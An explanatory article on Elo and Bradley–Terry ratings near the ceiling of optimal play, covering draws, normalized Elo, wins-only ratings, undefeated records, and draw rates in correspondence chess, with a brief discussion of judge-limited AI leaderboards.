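# Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings when competitors approach optimal play

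## How pairwise ratings turn results into numbers

An Elo rating is a numerical estimate of a competitor's strength, based on the results of one-on-one contests. Arpad Elo developed the system for American chess players around 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) still uses it. The Bradley–Terry model has the same formula for the chance of winning and differs mainly in how it calculates ratings from results. Testers of chess programs, developers of game-playing AI and operators of chatbot leaderboards use one or the other because they can observe who beat whom but cannot measure strength directly.

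Elo and Bradley–Terry both need competitors who sometimes beat each other. When competitors rarely make mistakes, or when the people judging them can't tell which did better, most comparisons end in a draw or are decided by chance. The ratings then end up close together, even if the competitors still differ in skill.

### From a rating gap to an expected score

Chess awards 1 point for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A competitor's expected score, E, is the average number of points it earns per game against a given opponent. If D is the competitor's rating minus the opponent's, then

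E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 200-point lead, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For a 400-point lead, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The opponent's expected score is the remaining 0.09, so the odds are 10 to 1. These odds are for points rather than wins, so where draws are common, a player can score 91 points in 100 games with 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, started from a slightly different curve. He assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following a normal distribution, and took the expected score from the chance that one player outperforms the other. The two curves agree at a rating difference of 200 points. At 400 points, the normal curve gives 0.923 and the formula above gives 0.909. The official table of FIDE (2023) still shows 0.92, but the formula is now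 the usual choice elsewhere.

After a game, the rating moves in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score, and K sets how far a single game can move the rating. FIDE uses a K of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for those who have reached 2400. Suppose K is 10 and a 2600 player meets a 2400 player. The favourite's expected score is 0.76, so a win adds 2.4 points, a draw subtracts 2.6 and a loss subtracts 7.6. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. Over many games, the rating gap drifts toward the value at which expected scores match actual results.

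### Fitting all the results at once

This running update suits people, who improve and decline and play a few games at a time. A fixed version of a chess program does not change, so it makes more sense to take all its results together and ignore their order. The Bradley–Terry model allows this. It gives each competitor i a positive strength π_i and sets

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

This is the Elo formula in other units. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives the conversion as rating = r0 + 400 × log10(π), where π is the competitor's strength and r0 is any constant. A competitor ten times as strong as another is therefore rated 400 points higher.

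The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed results most probable. Suppose competitor i, with strength π_i, has won a_i comparisons, and i and j have met n_ij times. The likelihood is the product of π_i^(a_i) over all competitors, divided by the product of (π_i + π_j)^(n_ij) over all pairs. At the maximum, every competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A computer can find this maximum by repeating one update: each competitor's new strength is its number of wins divided by the sum, over its opponents, of n_ij/(π_i + π_j), and the new strengths are then rescaled to add up to 1.

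*Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) works through a taste test of four versions of one food product, with 372 comparisons. Starting from equal strengths of 0.25, repeating that step about ten times is typically enough to get the strengths to four decimal places. The last column below gives the fitted strengths on the Elo scale, with version 1 set to zero.

| Version | Times preferred | Comparisons | Fitted strength | Elo-scale rating |
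|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 251 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 261 | 0.519 | 272 |
| 3 | 56 | 117 | 0.229 | 131 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 | 0.143 | 49 |

Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the fit still puts version 3 ahead by 82 points, which implies that tasters would prefer it about 62% of the time. Much of the method's appeal is that it can link competitors who never met. The drawback is that the fit need not match the results of any single pairing exactly. For example, tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 80% of their direct comparisons, while the fitted strengths imply 83%.

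If a competitor has won every game, their strength has no finite estimate, because a higher strength always makes a perfect record more probable. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the condition for finite strengths, which is that however the competitors are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that under the same condition the solution is unique apart from its scale. FIDE by convention treats a perfect score as a lead of 800 points.

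Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* traces the Bradley–Terry model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rank chess players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, and who tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. The idea then went mostly unused for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 while working on sensory tests, in which people find it easier to judge a few samples at a time than many. One of their examples compared roast pork from hogs on different diets. Elo developed his chess ratings separately and did not cite Zermelo, but the methods are closely related. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) derives the Elo update as a single small step toward a better Bradley–Terry fit, taken after each game.

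### Zero points, draws and the single number

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 to every rating leaves every prediction the same, so whoever publishes a list has to choose its zero point. Zermelo made his strengths add up to 100. Elo kept 2000 as the reference point because chess players were already used to it.

A rating has meaning only within its pool, the set of competitors rated against one another. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* analysed one database of human games and another of games between chess programs. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was rated 2872 on the human list, and the top program was rated 3496 on the computer list. The 624-point difference can't be used to predict results between them unless enough games connect the two pools.

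A draw normally counts as half a win and half a loss. Zermelo's model had no draws, but he suggested including them by doubling all the wins and losses, then entering each draw as one win and one loss. This gives the right strengths, although Glickman warns that doubling the sample makes them look more precise than they are. With half-points, 10 wins and 90 draws in 100 games count the same as 55 wins and 45 losses. Both score 55 points and imply a rating lead of 35. Elo thought this proper because the system uses points to predict points, so how a player earned them doesn't matter. That defence is reasonable for ordinary players but weaker for near-perfect ones, because the 35-point lead does not reflect that a competitor went 100 games without losing. Some later models give draws their own probability.

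Giving each competitor one number also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Bradley–Terry model requires a strict version in which odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Real competitors can break this rule. Balduzzi and colleagues point out the extreme case of rock, paper and scissors, where all three get the same rating even though every pairing has a certain winner.

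### Perfect play and the value of a game

In some games it is possible to say exactly what playing without mistakes means. Noughts and crosses, in which two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid and three in a row wins, is small enough to work out in full. Start with the finished grids and label each one a win, a loss or a draw. Then step back one move at a time:

- A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
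- It is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.
- Otherwise it is a draw.

Working back to the empty grid gives it the label of a draw. This is the game value, the result when both sides play optimally. Optimal play means never giving away the result that a position guarantees against best replies. Zermelo proved in 1913 that chess also has a game value, meaning either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. But chess has far too many positions to label one by one.

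Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game. Each scores exactly 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry fit to their games against each other gives them equal ratings. Elo ratings converge to the same result gradually. If the two start 200 points apart and K is 10, each draw moves a few points from the higher rating to the lower, and the gap falls to 100 after about 25 games and keeps shrinking toward zero. This is the simplest case of the bunching, and the equal ratings are correct here because neither player can beat the other.

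Two perfect players can still earn different ratings. In tic-tac-toe, opening in a corner and opening in the centre are both optimal, but the corner opening leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight (the centre), while the centre opening leaves four (the corners). Against a beginner who replies at random, the corner opening therefore produces a winning position seven times in eight, and the centre opening only four times in eight. If the pool includes some beginners, the corner player will probably earn the higher rating, although it can never beat the centre player. Once a player has stopped making mistakes, it can improve only by choosing better among equally sound moves, and this affects results only while opponents still make mistakes.

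Ratings can bunch together even in a game without draws, such as Hex. Players place stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so draws are impossible, and the first player wins with perfect play.

Moving first is a smaller advantage in chess, worth about 35 rating points between the human players in Berg's study, but it is enough to distort a short match. Testers therefore often use game pairs, in which two games are played from the same starting position with the sides swapped and scored as one unit. Two perfect Hex players each win one game of every pair. Many Hex players let the second player swap sides after the first move, in which case perfect play favours the second player, but the pairs still split. Perfect players never draw in Hex and always draw in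 noughts and crosses, but in both games they average 0.5 points per game, so the rating gap between them is zero.

### Two ceilings

A ceiling is a level above which better performance no longer changes the results of comparisons. In the games above, competitors reach it when they stop making mistakes. The rules decide who won, so there is no difference in the result for even an expert referee to find.

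Contests that depend on a judge can reach a ceiling much earlier, while the competitors are still making mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each write a proof for every problem in a set, and a judge picks the better proof or calls a tie. One system is right 99% of the time and the other 90%, independently of each other. If the judge catches every error and calls a tie when the proofs are equally good, the stronger system's average score is 0.545, a lead of about 31 points. With the same proofs, the lead falls to about 16 points if the judge catches only half of the errors, and to zero if the judge catches none and can only call ties or guess.

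Even the perfect judge in this example reports only a small lead, because both systems are right on 89% of the problems. The competitors are approaching their ceiling, and a weaker judge also misses part of the remaining difference between them. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, may well reflect both effects. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that voters were 1.37 times as likely to declare a draw on the easiest questions, and that closeness in rating barely predicted draws. This is consistent with competitors making no mistakes on easy questions.

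A limit on judges' ability should also show up in the votes that pick a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, reason that if voters became less able to tell answers apart, the stronger model's share of those votes would move toward one half. For pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena, that share stayed flat through the first eight months of 2024. Voters had not lost their ability to tell those models apart, but the result doesn't show how well they can tell much stronger ones apart. A share near one half could also mean that two models are equally good, and finding out which explanation is right requires checking the answers by some means other than votes.

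## Calculating how much a result can reveal near the ceiling

Two perfect players correctly end up with equal ratings. Two nearly perfect players are harder to rate when one is closer to perfect than the other. A simple model shows how small the rating gap between them becomes and how many games it takes to detect. That number of games measures resolving power, which is how well a set of comparisons tells two competitors apart.

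### A model of rare mistakes

Take a game whose value is a draw. In each game, player A makes a losing mistake with probability a, and player B does so with probability b, independently of A. A losing mistake is one that turns a drawn position into a lost one. A player loses when only that player errs. If neither errs, the game is a draw, and if both err, assume that the mistakes cancel out and the game is also a draw. Then

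chance that A wins = b(1 − a)

chance that A loses = a(1 − b)

draw rate = 1 − a − b + 2ab

A's expected score is 1/2 plus half the difference between the first two lines. The ab terms cancel, which leaves

E = 1/2 + (b − a)/2

Suppose A errs in 10% of games and B in 20%. A wins 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of games, loses 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% and draws the other 74%, so A's expected score E is 0.55. Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap gives 400 × log10(E/(1 − E)) = 400 × log10(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points.

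The next step is to work out how far luck can move the result. Between closely matched players, a draw scores almost exactly the average, so it adds almost nothing to the spread of scores. A win or a loss is half a point away from the average, and half squared is a quarter. The variance of one game's score is therefore about

variance = (1 − draw rate)/4

Here the variance is about 0.26/4 = 0.065, so the standard deviation is 0.255. (The exact variance is smaller by the square of the lead, here 0.0025, but the difference matters only in lopsided matches.) The average score over n games has a standard error of 0.255/√n. A common rule of thumb is to believe a lead once it reaches two standard errors. Setting 0.05 equal to 2 × 0.255/√n gives n = 104, or about 100 games.

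The table repeats these steps with mistakes ten times and a hundred times rarer. A always errs half as often as B.

| | 10% against 20% | 1% against 2% | 0.1% against 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 18% | 1.98% | 0.1998% |
| A loses | 8% | 0.98% | 0.0998% |
| Draw rate | 74% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| A's expected score | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Elo gap | 35 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Variance of a game's score | 0.065 | 0.0074 | 0.00075 |
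| Games for two standard errors | about 100 | about 1,200 | about 12,000 |

At these lengths, the expected lead equals two standard errors, so the actual lead will exceed two standard errors about half the time. A tester who wants an 84% chance of a clear result needs an expected lead of three standard errors, which takes 2.25 times as many games.

For small leads, the Elo gap is about 347 × (b − a), so it shrinks in proportion to the error rates. The number of games needed to detect it grows only in inverse proportion to those rates, because more draws also mean less noise. When nearly every game is drawn, a few extra wins are easier to detect. If the noise stayed the same, a lead ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many games, or about 10,000 in the second case and a million in the third.

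Counting only the decisive games shows why. If A wins twice as often as it loses, 36 decisive games should split into about 24 wins and 12 losses. The difference of 12 is two standard errors, because its standard error is √36 = 6. The second and third cases both need about 36 decisive games. Draws take time to play but don't add noise to the comparison.

This advantage disappears if chance decides the games that would have been drawn, much as happens when voters guess. If a coin toss settled every drawn game in the second case, A would keep the same 3.5-point lead, but the test would need 40,000 games.

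### Normalized Elo

Engine developers usually look for much smaller improvements than a halving of mistakes. Suppose a new version errs in 0.9% of games and the old one in 1%. The Elo gap is 0.35, the same as in the last column of the table, but a two-standard-error result takes about 75,000 games instead of 12,000. The number of games needed to detect a given Elo gap therefore depends on how many of them are drawn.

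Normalized Elo corrects for this. It divides the lead in expected score by the standard deviation of a game's score, σ, and puts the result on an Elo-like scale:

normalized Elo = 347 × (E − 1/2)/σ

With this constant, normalized and ordinary Elo agree for small leads when there are no draws. The first case in the table gives a normalized Elo of 347 × 0.05/0.255, or 68, the second gives 20 and the third gives 6. From the first case to the third, the Elo gap falls a hundredfold, but normalized Elo falls only about tenfold. The number of games needed for two standard errors is (695/normalized Elo)², which gives the same 100, 1,200 and 12,000 as before.

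Michel Van den Bergh, who devised normalized Elo, said in a discussion among chess programmers opened by vondele (2024), *Add normalized game pair Elo to stats*, that the measure makes no assumption about draws and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games needed to prove one engine stronger. In an earlier forum post (Michel, *Opening testing suites efficiency*), he warned that it isn't enough to show that a test set-up "amplifies elo" or "reduces noise", because resolving power depends on the ratio of Elo to noise.

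In their FAQ, the developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, describe a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win that nonetheless produces a small Elo difference. The score is 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo points. That is about 3.7 standard errors above even, whereas the same score over 100 games without draws would be only 1.7 above, which could easily be luck. Normalized Elo is 129 for the actual match and 59 for the drawless one.

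Fishtest, the system that Stockfish's developers use to test proposed changes, sets its pass and fail thresholds in normalized Elo and calculates σ from game pairs rather than single games. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, using normalized Elo makes the expected length of a test depend only on the thresholds, whatever the draw rate or the set of starting positions. Stockfish's *Useful data* shows the same property in thirteen matches of 2,000 games each, where the margin of error ranges from 7.6 to 9.9 points on ordinary Elo but is always 15.23 on normalized Elo.

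Results on the same page provide a check on the model. Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 from balanced openings, first with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, then with six times as long. More time means fewer mistakes on both sides, so the Elo gap should shrink, and it fell 34%, from 108 to 72. Normalized Elo, calculated from the game-pair counts, fell 20%, from 222 to 178. If both versions' mistakes became rarer by the same factor, the model predicts that normalized Elo should fall in proportion to the square root of the Elo gap, which would be a fall of 19%.

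Kai Laskos, a regular on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, made a wider comparison in *Wilo rating properties from FGRL rating lists*. The 11 engines compared had played one another in both one-minute and one-hour games. In the longer games, Elo gaps were 46% smaller and normalized Elo gaps were 23% smaller, compared with the 27% that the square-root rule predicts for normalized Elo. Both data sets fit the model fairly well, although neither includes data on how often the engines made mistakes.

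Normalized Elo is useful for planning tests between two competitors, but it does not work as a rating scale for a whole pool. A rating scale needs gaps that add up, so that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Laskos, in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span*, checked this with engines spread over about 1,500 Elo points. Before scaling by 347, the five steps from the strongest engine to the weakest added up to 5.3, but a direct match between those two gave 41.8, because σ is close to zero when one side wins almost every game. The gaps did roughly add up for three closely matched engines, where the two steps totaled 0.19 and the direct match gave 0.17.

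### The most a perfect player can gain

If A never makes mistakes, then a = 0 and its expected score against B is 1/2 + b/2, the maximum possible. This gives A a lead of 70 Elo points if B errs in 20% of games, 7 points if B errs in 2%, and 0.7 points if B errs in 0.2%. In each case, a player who errs half as often as B has about half that lead.

The cap on a perfect player's lead depends entirely on the opponent, because a perfect player can take only the points that the opponent's mistakes give away. A small lead at the top of a rating list is therefore compatible with the leader being perfect and with it being only slightly better than second place. Wikipedia's *Elo rating* article says that a strong enough chess engine can count on taking at least a quarter of the points from a flawless opponent. A 75% score corresponds to a 191-point lead, so a perfect player could lead such an engine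 by at most 191 points in their direct games.

A tester might want to know whether a competitor is perfect or errs once in a thousand games. If the tester had a perfect player, that player would beat a competitor with this error rate about once in a thousand games and never lose. Four wins and no losses would satisfy the two-standard-error rule, but the rule is unreliable with so few decisive games. If the players were equal, a side chosen in advance would win four decisive games out of four one time in 16. It would win six out of six only one time in 64, so six wins would be safer evidence, but collecting them would take about 6,000 games.

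### Ratings from decisive games only

One way to handle all these draws is to leave them out. Chess programmers call the resulting rating Wilo, for wins and losses. If A has W wins and L losses against B, the Wilo gap is 400 × log10(W/L). In the three cases above, the win-to-loss ratios are 2.25, 2.02 and 2.00, so the Wilo gaps are 141, 122 and 121 points, while the Elo gaps fall a hundredfold.

This steadiness follows from the model. The chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses is b/(1 − b) divided by a/(1 − a), the ratio of B's odds of making a mistake to A's. The decisive games therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with each player's strength equal to (1 − error rate)/error rate. Halving a small error rate adds about 120 points, however small the rate already was.

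Real engines behave much the same way. Laskos found that wins-only gaps grew by 9% in the comparison of one-minute and one-hour games, where Elo gaps shrank by 46%. In an earlier run with ten engines, wins-only gaps had grown by 4%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

The drawback appears when one player keeps improving and the other does not. In the next table, B errs in 2% of games throughout.

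| A's error rate | Elo gap | Wins-only gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.47 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 6.60 | 524 |
| 0.01% | 6.91 | 924 |
| 0 | 6.95 | no finite value |

The Elo gap hardly changes after the second row because A is already close to its cap, while the wins-only gap keeps growing without limit. The Elo column is the right one for predicting how many points A will score, and the improvement from 0.1% to 0.01% barely matters for that purpose. The wins-only column is much better for tracking whether A's developers are still removing mistakes, as long as there are enough losses to estimate it.

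That condition is hard to meet. The standard error of a wins-only gap is about 174 × √(1/W + 1/L), so it depends mostly on the count of the rarer result. In Blass's (2021) forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, the programmer Ed Schröder posted a wins-only list on which Stockfish 13 had 1,157 wins and 46 losses. Its rating of 4098 had a margin of error of 51 points, nearly all due to the small number of losses. A newer Stockfish version with only 20 losses had a margin of 83. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, pointed out in the same thread that too few games remain if testers play long games from ordinary openings and throw out the draws.

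Leaving out draws doesn't make a match more conclusive either, because one side's lead in standard errors is about (W − L)/√(W + L), which doesn't depend on draws. It does change the apparent size of the lead, and people disagree about whether this is an improvement. In the discussion of Wilo that Laskos started, Kaufman imagined two engines that each had 75 wins and 25 losses against a third, but one of them also had 100 draws. They get the same wins-only rating. Elo puts the one without draws 102 points higher, and Kaufman thought anyone would bet on it in a direct match. Laskos answered that both records are equally strong evidence of being better than the third engine. Kaufman and Laskos were both right, because a draw is little evidence of who is stronger but does suggest that the difference is small.

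Another forum member, Dann Corbit, gave the extreme example of two engines that play 6 × 10²³ games and draw all but 100, which the first engine wins. Corbit considered them equally strong for all practical purposes. The Elo gap would be far too small to notice, but the wins-only gap is infinite. As a third participant noted, the second engine gets no credit under Wilo for drawing almost every game.

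### Competitors that never lose

Infinite ratings are common near the ceiling. In the third case of the model, A errs in 0.1% of games and B in 0.2%, so over 1,000 games A wins two and loses one on average. In 45% of such matches, at least one of those two counts is zero, which makes a rating gap calculated from wins alone either infinite or undefined.

When a competitor has a perfect record, a higher strength always fits better. If A wins all 20 games against B, that record has a probability of 0.0003 if A is twice as strong as B, 0.82 if A is a hundred times as strong, and 0.98 if A is a thousand times as strong. A program that improves its estimates step by step will keep raising A's rating until it reaches a preset stopping point, so the rating it prints depends on the stopping rule. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*,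 note that when such a program hits its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates don't exist.

Other opponents don't necessarily fix this. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that the condition for finite strengths applies to groups as well as to single competitors. Two near-perfect engines might beat each other now and then while neither ever loses to anyone else. The rating difference between them is then finite, but their lead over everyone else is infinite.

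Butler and Whelan give a procedure for finding the affected pairs before fitting anything. Draw an arrow from each winner to each loser, then follow the arrows between any two competitors:

- If a path leads from each to the other, their estimated chance of winning lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If paths lead only one way, the competitor at the start has an estimated 100% chance of winning.
- If no path leads either way, the results say nothing about that pairing.

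Counting a draw as half a win and half a loss usually removes the problem, because each draw adds an arrow in each direction. A perfect player who has drawn even once with a connected opponent gets a finite rating. The same rule also squeezes ratings together near the ceiling.

When there are no draws to use, statisticians can adjust the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) changes the table of wins and losses so that a path of wins always leads from each competitor to every other, which gives a unique finite solution. But when a competitor has no losses, the answer depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. If a tester simply adds half a win and half a loss to a 20–0 record, the lead is 645 points, while adding a tenth of each gives 921. A published rating for an undefeated competitor should therefore come with the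 adjustment that produced it, and is better read as a lower bound.

### Why weak opponents tell so little

Undefeated records are most common against weak opponents, where each game also gives the least information about the rating gap. In a game without draws, that information is proportional to E × (1 − E), where E is the expected score. The product is 0.25 between equals, 0.083 at a gap of 400 points and 0.0098 at 800 points. A tester therefore needs about 25 games against an opponent 800 points weaker to learn as much as from one game between equals. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes a related result that Simons and Yao first proved in 1999. When everyone plays everyone, finite rating estimates are very likely if there are enough comparisons and the competitors' strengths don't differ too much.

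The widely spread engines in Laskos's test of normalized Elo show how little lopsided matches can reveal. The two strongest, SF2 and T2, each played 7,000 games against the weakest, Ha1. SF2 won 6,996 and drew 4, while T2 won 6,991, drew 8 and lost 1. Their scores differed by three points, or about 1.5 standard errors, so 14,000 games were not enough to separate them. When SF2 and T2 played each other, SF2 scored 72%, a lead of 166 Elo points. In that matchup, 14 games would have been enough for a two-standard-error result.

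The same problem makes it nearly impossible to place a top engine on the human rating scale. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a human would have to play the engine long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

### Where the model is too simple

The model treats a mistake as something that either happens or doesn't. In chess, most inaccuracies don't lose by themselves, because a wide range of positions is still drawn. Naphthalin, who worked on the engine Leela, wrote in the discussion opened by vondele that this is why Elo gaps at the top are not additive. A might beat B by 20 points and B might beat C by 20, while A beats C by 60 or more. In the error model, A would beat C by about 40.

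A small change to the model reproduces the effect. Suppose inaccuracies build up over a game, and a player wins only if the opponent's total exceeds theirs by at least three standard deviations of the game-to-game variation. A player who is better by half a standard deviation on average wins 0.62% of games, loses 0.02% and leads by about 2 Elo points. With an advantage of a full standard deviation, the player wins 2.3%, almost never loses and leads by about 8 points. Doubling the difference in skill roughly quadruples the lead. The win-to-loss ratios are also much higher than 2 to 1, so the steady 2-to-1 ratio in the three cases results from the assumptions and is not a general law.

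Error rates also depend on the opponent. Some engines have a contempt setting, which makes them avoid draws against weaker opponents by keeping the position complicated. The extra risk raises an engine's Elo rating if the opponent makes enough additional mistakes. Laskos had three versions of Komodo play 2,000 games each against the weaker engine Andscacs. Compared with the version with contempt turned off, the version with a contempt of 30 won 67 more games and lost 19 more. Its Elo rating was 19 points higher, but its wins-only rating was 25 points lower. Neither difference is certain, because the margins of error were wide, but the example shows how the choice of scale can change which version looks better.

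An opponent may also fail to punish a mistake. If both players punish only half of each other's mistakes, error rates of 1% and 2% act like 0.5% and 1%, so the Elo gap halves and the number of games needed to detect it doubles. If A punishes every mistake and B punishes only half, A's lead grows from 3.5 Elo points to 5.2, although the error rates haven't changed. Laskos suggested that a "swindling" engine, which is good at setting problems for opponents, might have a higher Elo rating than an engine that plays a larger share of perfect moves. A rating therefore combines a player's own accuracy with its skill at causing and exploiting errors.

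Finally, mistakes are not spread evenly over positions. Suppose only one starting position in twenty is difficult, and A errs in 20% of games from the difficult positions and B in 40%. Neither errs in games from the other positions. Their overall error rates are still 1% and 2%, and the Elo gap is still 3.5 points, but the draw rate rises from 97.0% to 97.8%, and the number of games needed falls from about 1,200 to 880. Nearly all of those games are wasted on easy positions. A tester who knew which positions were difficult and used only those would need about 44 games.

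## Judging how close a pool is to perfect play

When the best competitors in a pool have nearly equal ratings, they may all be close to perfect play or all equally far from it. The ratings alone don't show which, and in chess all the other evidence is indirect.

### Draws in correspondence chess

If chess is a draw with optimal play, near-perfect players should draw almost every game. Correspondence chess is a good place to check this because the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players use engines, and finalists in its 32nd world championship had 50 days for every ten moves. The table's counts up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. Those for the 33rd come from the federation's own records, in Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), and those for the unfinished 34th come from Tani's 2026 report of the same title.

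| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 74 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75.0% |
| 27th | 2011–14 | 136 | 120 | 88.2% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 136 | 121 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
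| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 92.6% |
| 34th | since 2024 | about 57 of 105 finished by August 2026 | all | 100% so far |

The low draw rate for the 32nd final is misleading, because Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that 116 of the other 120 games, or 96.7%, were draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) noted that one player's games had ended abruptly in satisfactory positions, which suggests forfeits. In the US Chess forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions were even. The Spectator counted only one ordinary win in the other 120 games. The champion, Jon Edwards, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of the two wins that brought him the title came from a clerical error.

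The 33rd final had no ordinary wins. Alexander Dronov, a three-time champion, died in December 2023 after drawing six of his 16 games (*Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion*). The ten opponents still playing him each received a win, drew all their other games, and now share the title. Their score of 8.5 out of 16 corresponds to a lead of 22 Elo points over an average opponent, while the six who had already drawn with Dronov finished on exactly half. The difference reflects only which games were still in progress when he died.

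All 126 of the other games were draws. If the true rate of decisive games were 2.4%, 126 straight draws would happen about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower than that. In the model of rare mistakes, where each player occasionally turns a draw into a loss, each player then makes a losing mistake in at most about 1.2% of games. A perfect player would be rated no more than about 4 Elo points above the finalists.

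That calculation only covers mistakes that opponents punish. In the TalkChess thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing, and Uri Blass replied that all the players probably checked their moves with it. If Stockfish wrongly evaluates a losing move as safe, the opponent's copy may well make the same error, and the game still ends in a draw.

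In 2017 the neural-network program AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, a lead of 100 Elo points. Games between copies of Stockfish would have given little sign of this weakness. A member of the Chess.com discussion *God's chess rating*, started by jeremyRutman, recalled that Stockfish's mistakes had been hard to see until Leela, another neural-network engine, exposed them.

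There is also some evidence that the correspondence pool has not completely levelled out. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards attributed Russia's poor result in the Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept its players from getting powerful computers. If he is right, extra computing power still affects results, at least against players with much less. Edwards gave several reasons for the many draws at the top, including shared tools, openings with weaker choices removed and good defence. All of these reduce mistakes, but shared tools also make both players more likely to overlook the same ones.

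### Why a high draw rate is not enough

Strong players draw more with each other long before they are near perfect play. According to The Spectator, 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Yet the blog post *How strong are computer chess players* (2019) estimated that Stockfish would beat Carlsen more than 90% of the time. Human champions therefore reached a draw rate above 75% while still hundreds of Elo points below the best engines. Beginners also sometimes draw, because they don't know how to checkmate.

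Draw rates are also hard to compare when the rating gaps differ, and they can vary widely even when the gap is the same. A 60% score, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, could come from 55 wins, 10 draws and 35 losses, or from 25 wins, 70 draws and 5 losses. The second record is more typical of strong engines. Upsets are rarer in it, but the players are not necessarily close to perfect.

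Because chess has a wide drawing margin, a pool can draw nearly all its games and still be beatable. In the model where small inaccuracies build up and a player wins only by finishing at least three standard deviations ahead, two equal players draw 99.7% of their games. But a newcomer who is better by three standard deviations wins half of the games against them and draws the rest, for a lead of 191 Elo points. If mistakes were rare, separate events that happened equally often against any opponent, a perfect player would lead this pool by only half an Elo point. The draw rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which model is right.

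Decisive games are more informative than draws. If the value of chess is a draw, every win requires at least one losing mistake by the other side. The players in the first correspondence final therefore made such a mistake in at least 74% of their games. A low draw rate between evenly matched competitors is good evidence that they are far from perfect, but a high draw rate doesn't settle how close they are, because a stronger opponent might still beat them. If chess were instead a forced win for one side, every draw would contain a mistake. Nobody has proved that chess is a draw, although the steady rise in draw rates as play improves is strong evidence for it.

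Testers need ordinary starting positions for this check. Engine championships choose unbalanced openings to produce more wins, so their draw rates depend on the openings as well as the engines.

### Projecting the draw rate to 100%

A common way to estimate a perfect chess player's rating is to plot the draw rates of evenly matched players against their ratings, fit a straight line and find where it reaches 100%. In the TalkChess thread *Perfect play*, a member called megamau did this for engines on the CCRL rating list, using only opponents within 20 points of each other, and got 4,400. Kai Laskos, who also took part in the thread, had arrived at 4,450 by adding up the diminishing returns from improvements to Komodo. Rutman (2021) used humans and engines together in *God's Chess Rating* and got 5,237.

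These numbers depend heavily on the shape of the line. Suppose evenly matched players draw 50% of their games at a rating of 2800 and 75% at 3400. There are at least three ways to continue:

- A straight line reaches 100% at 4000.
- If the odds of a draw instead triple every 600 points, the draw rate is 90% at 4000 and 96% at 4600, and it never reaches 100%.
- In the model of rare mistakes, players who draw 75% of their games with equals are only 51 points below a perfect player, which puts the ceiling at about 3450.

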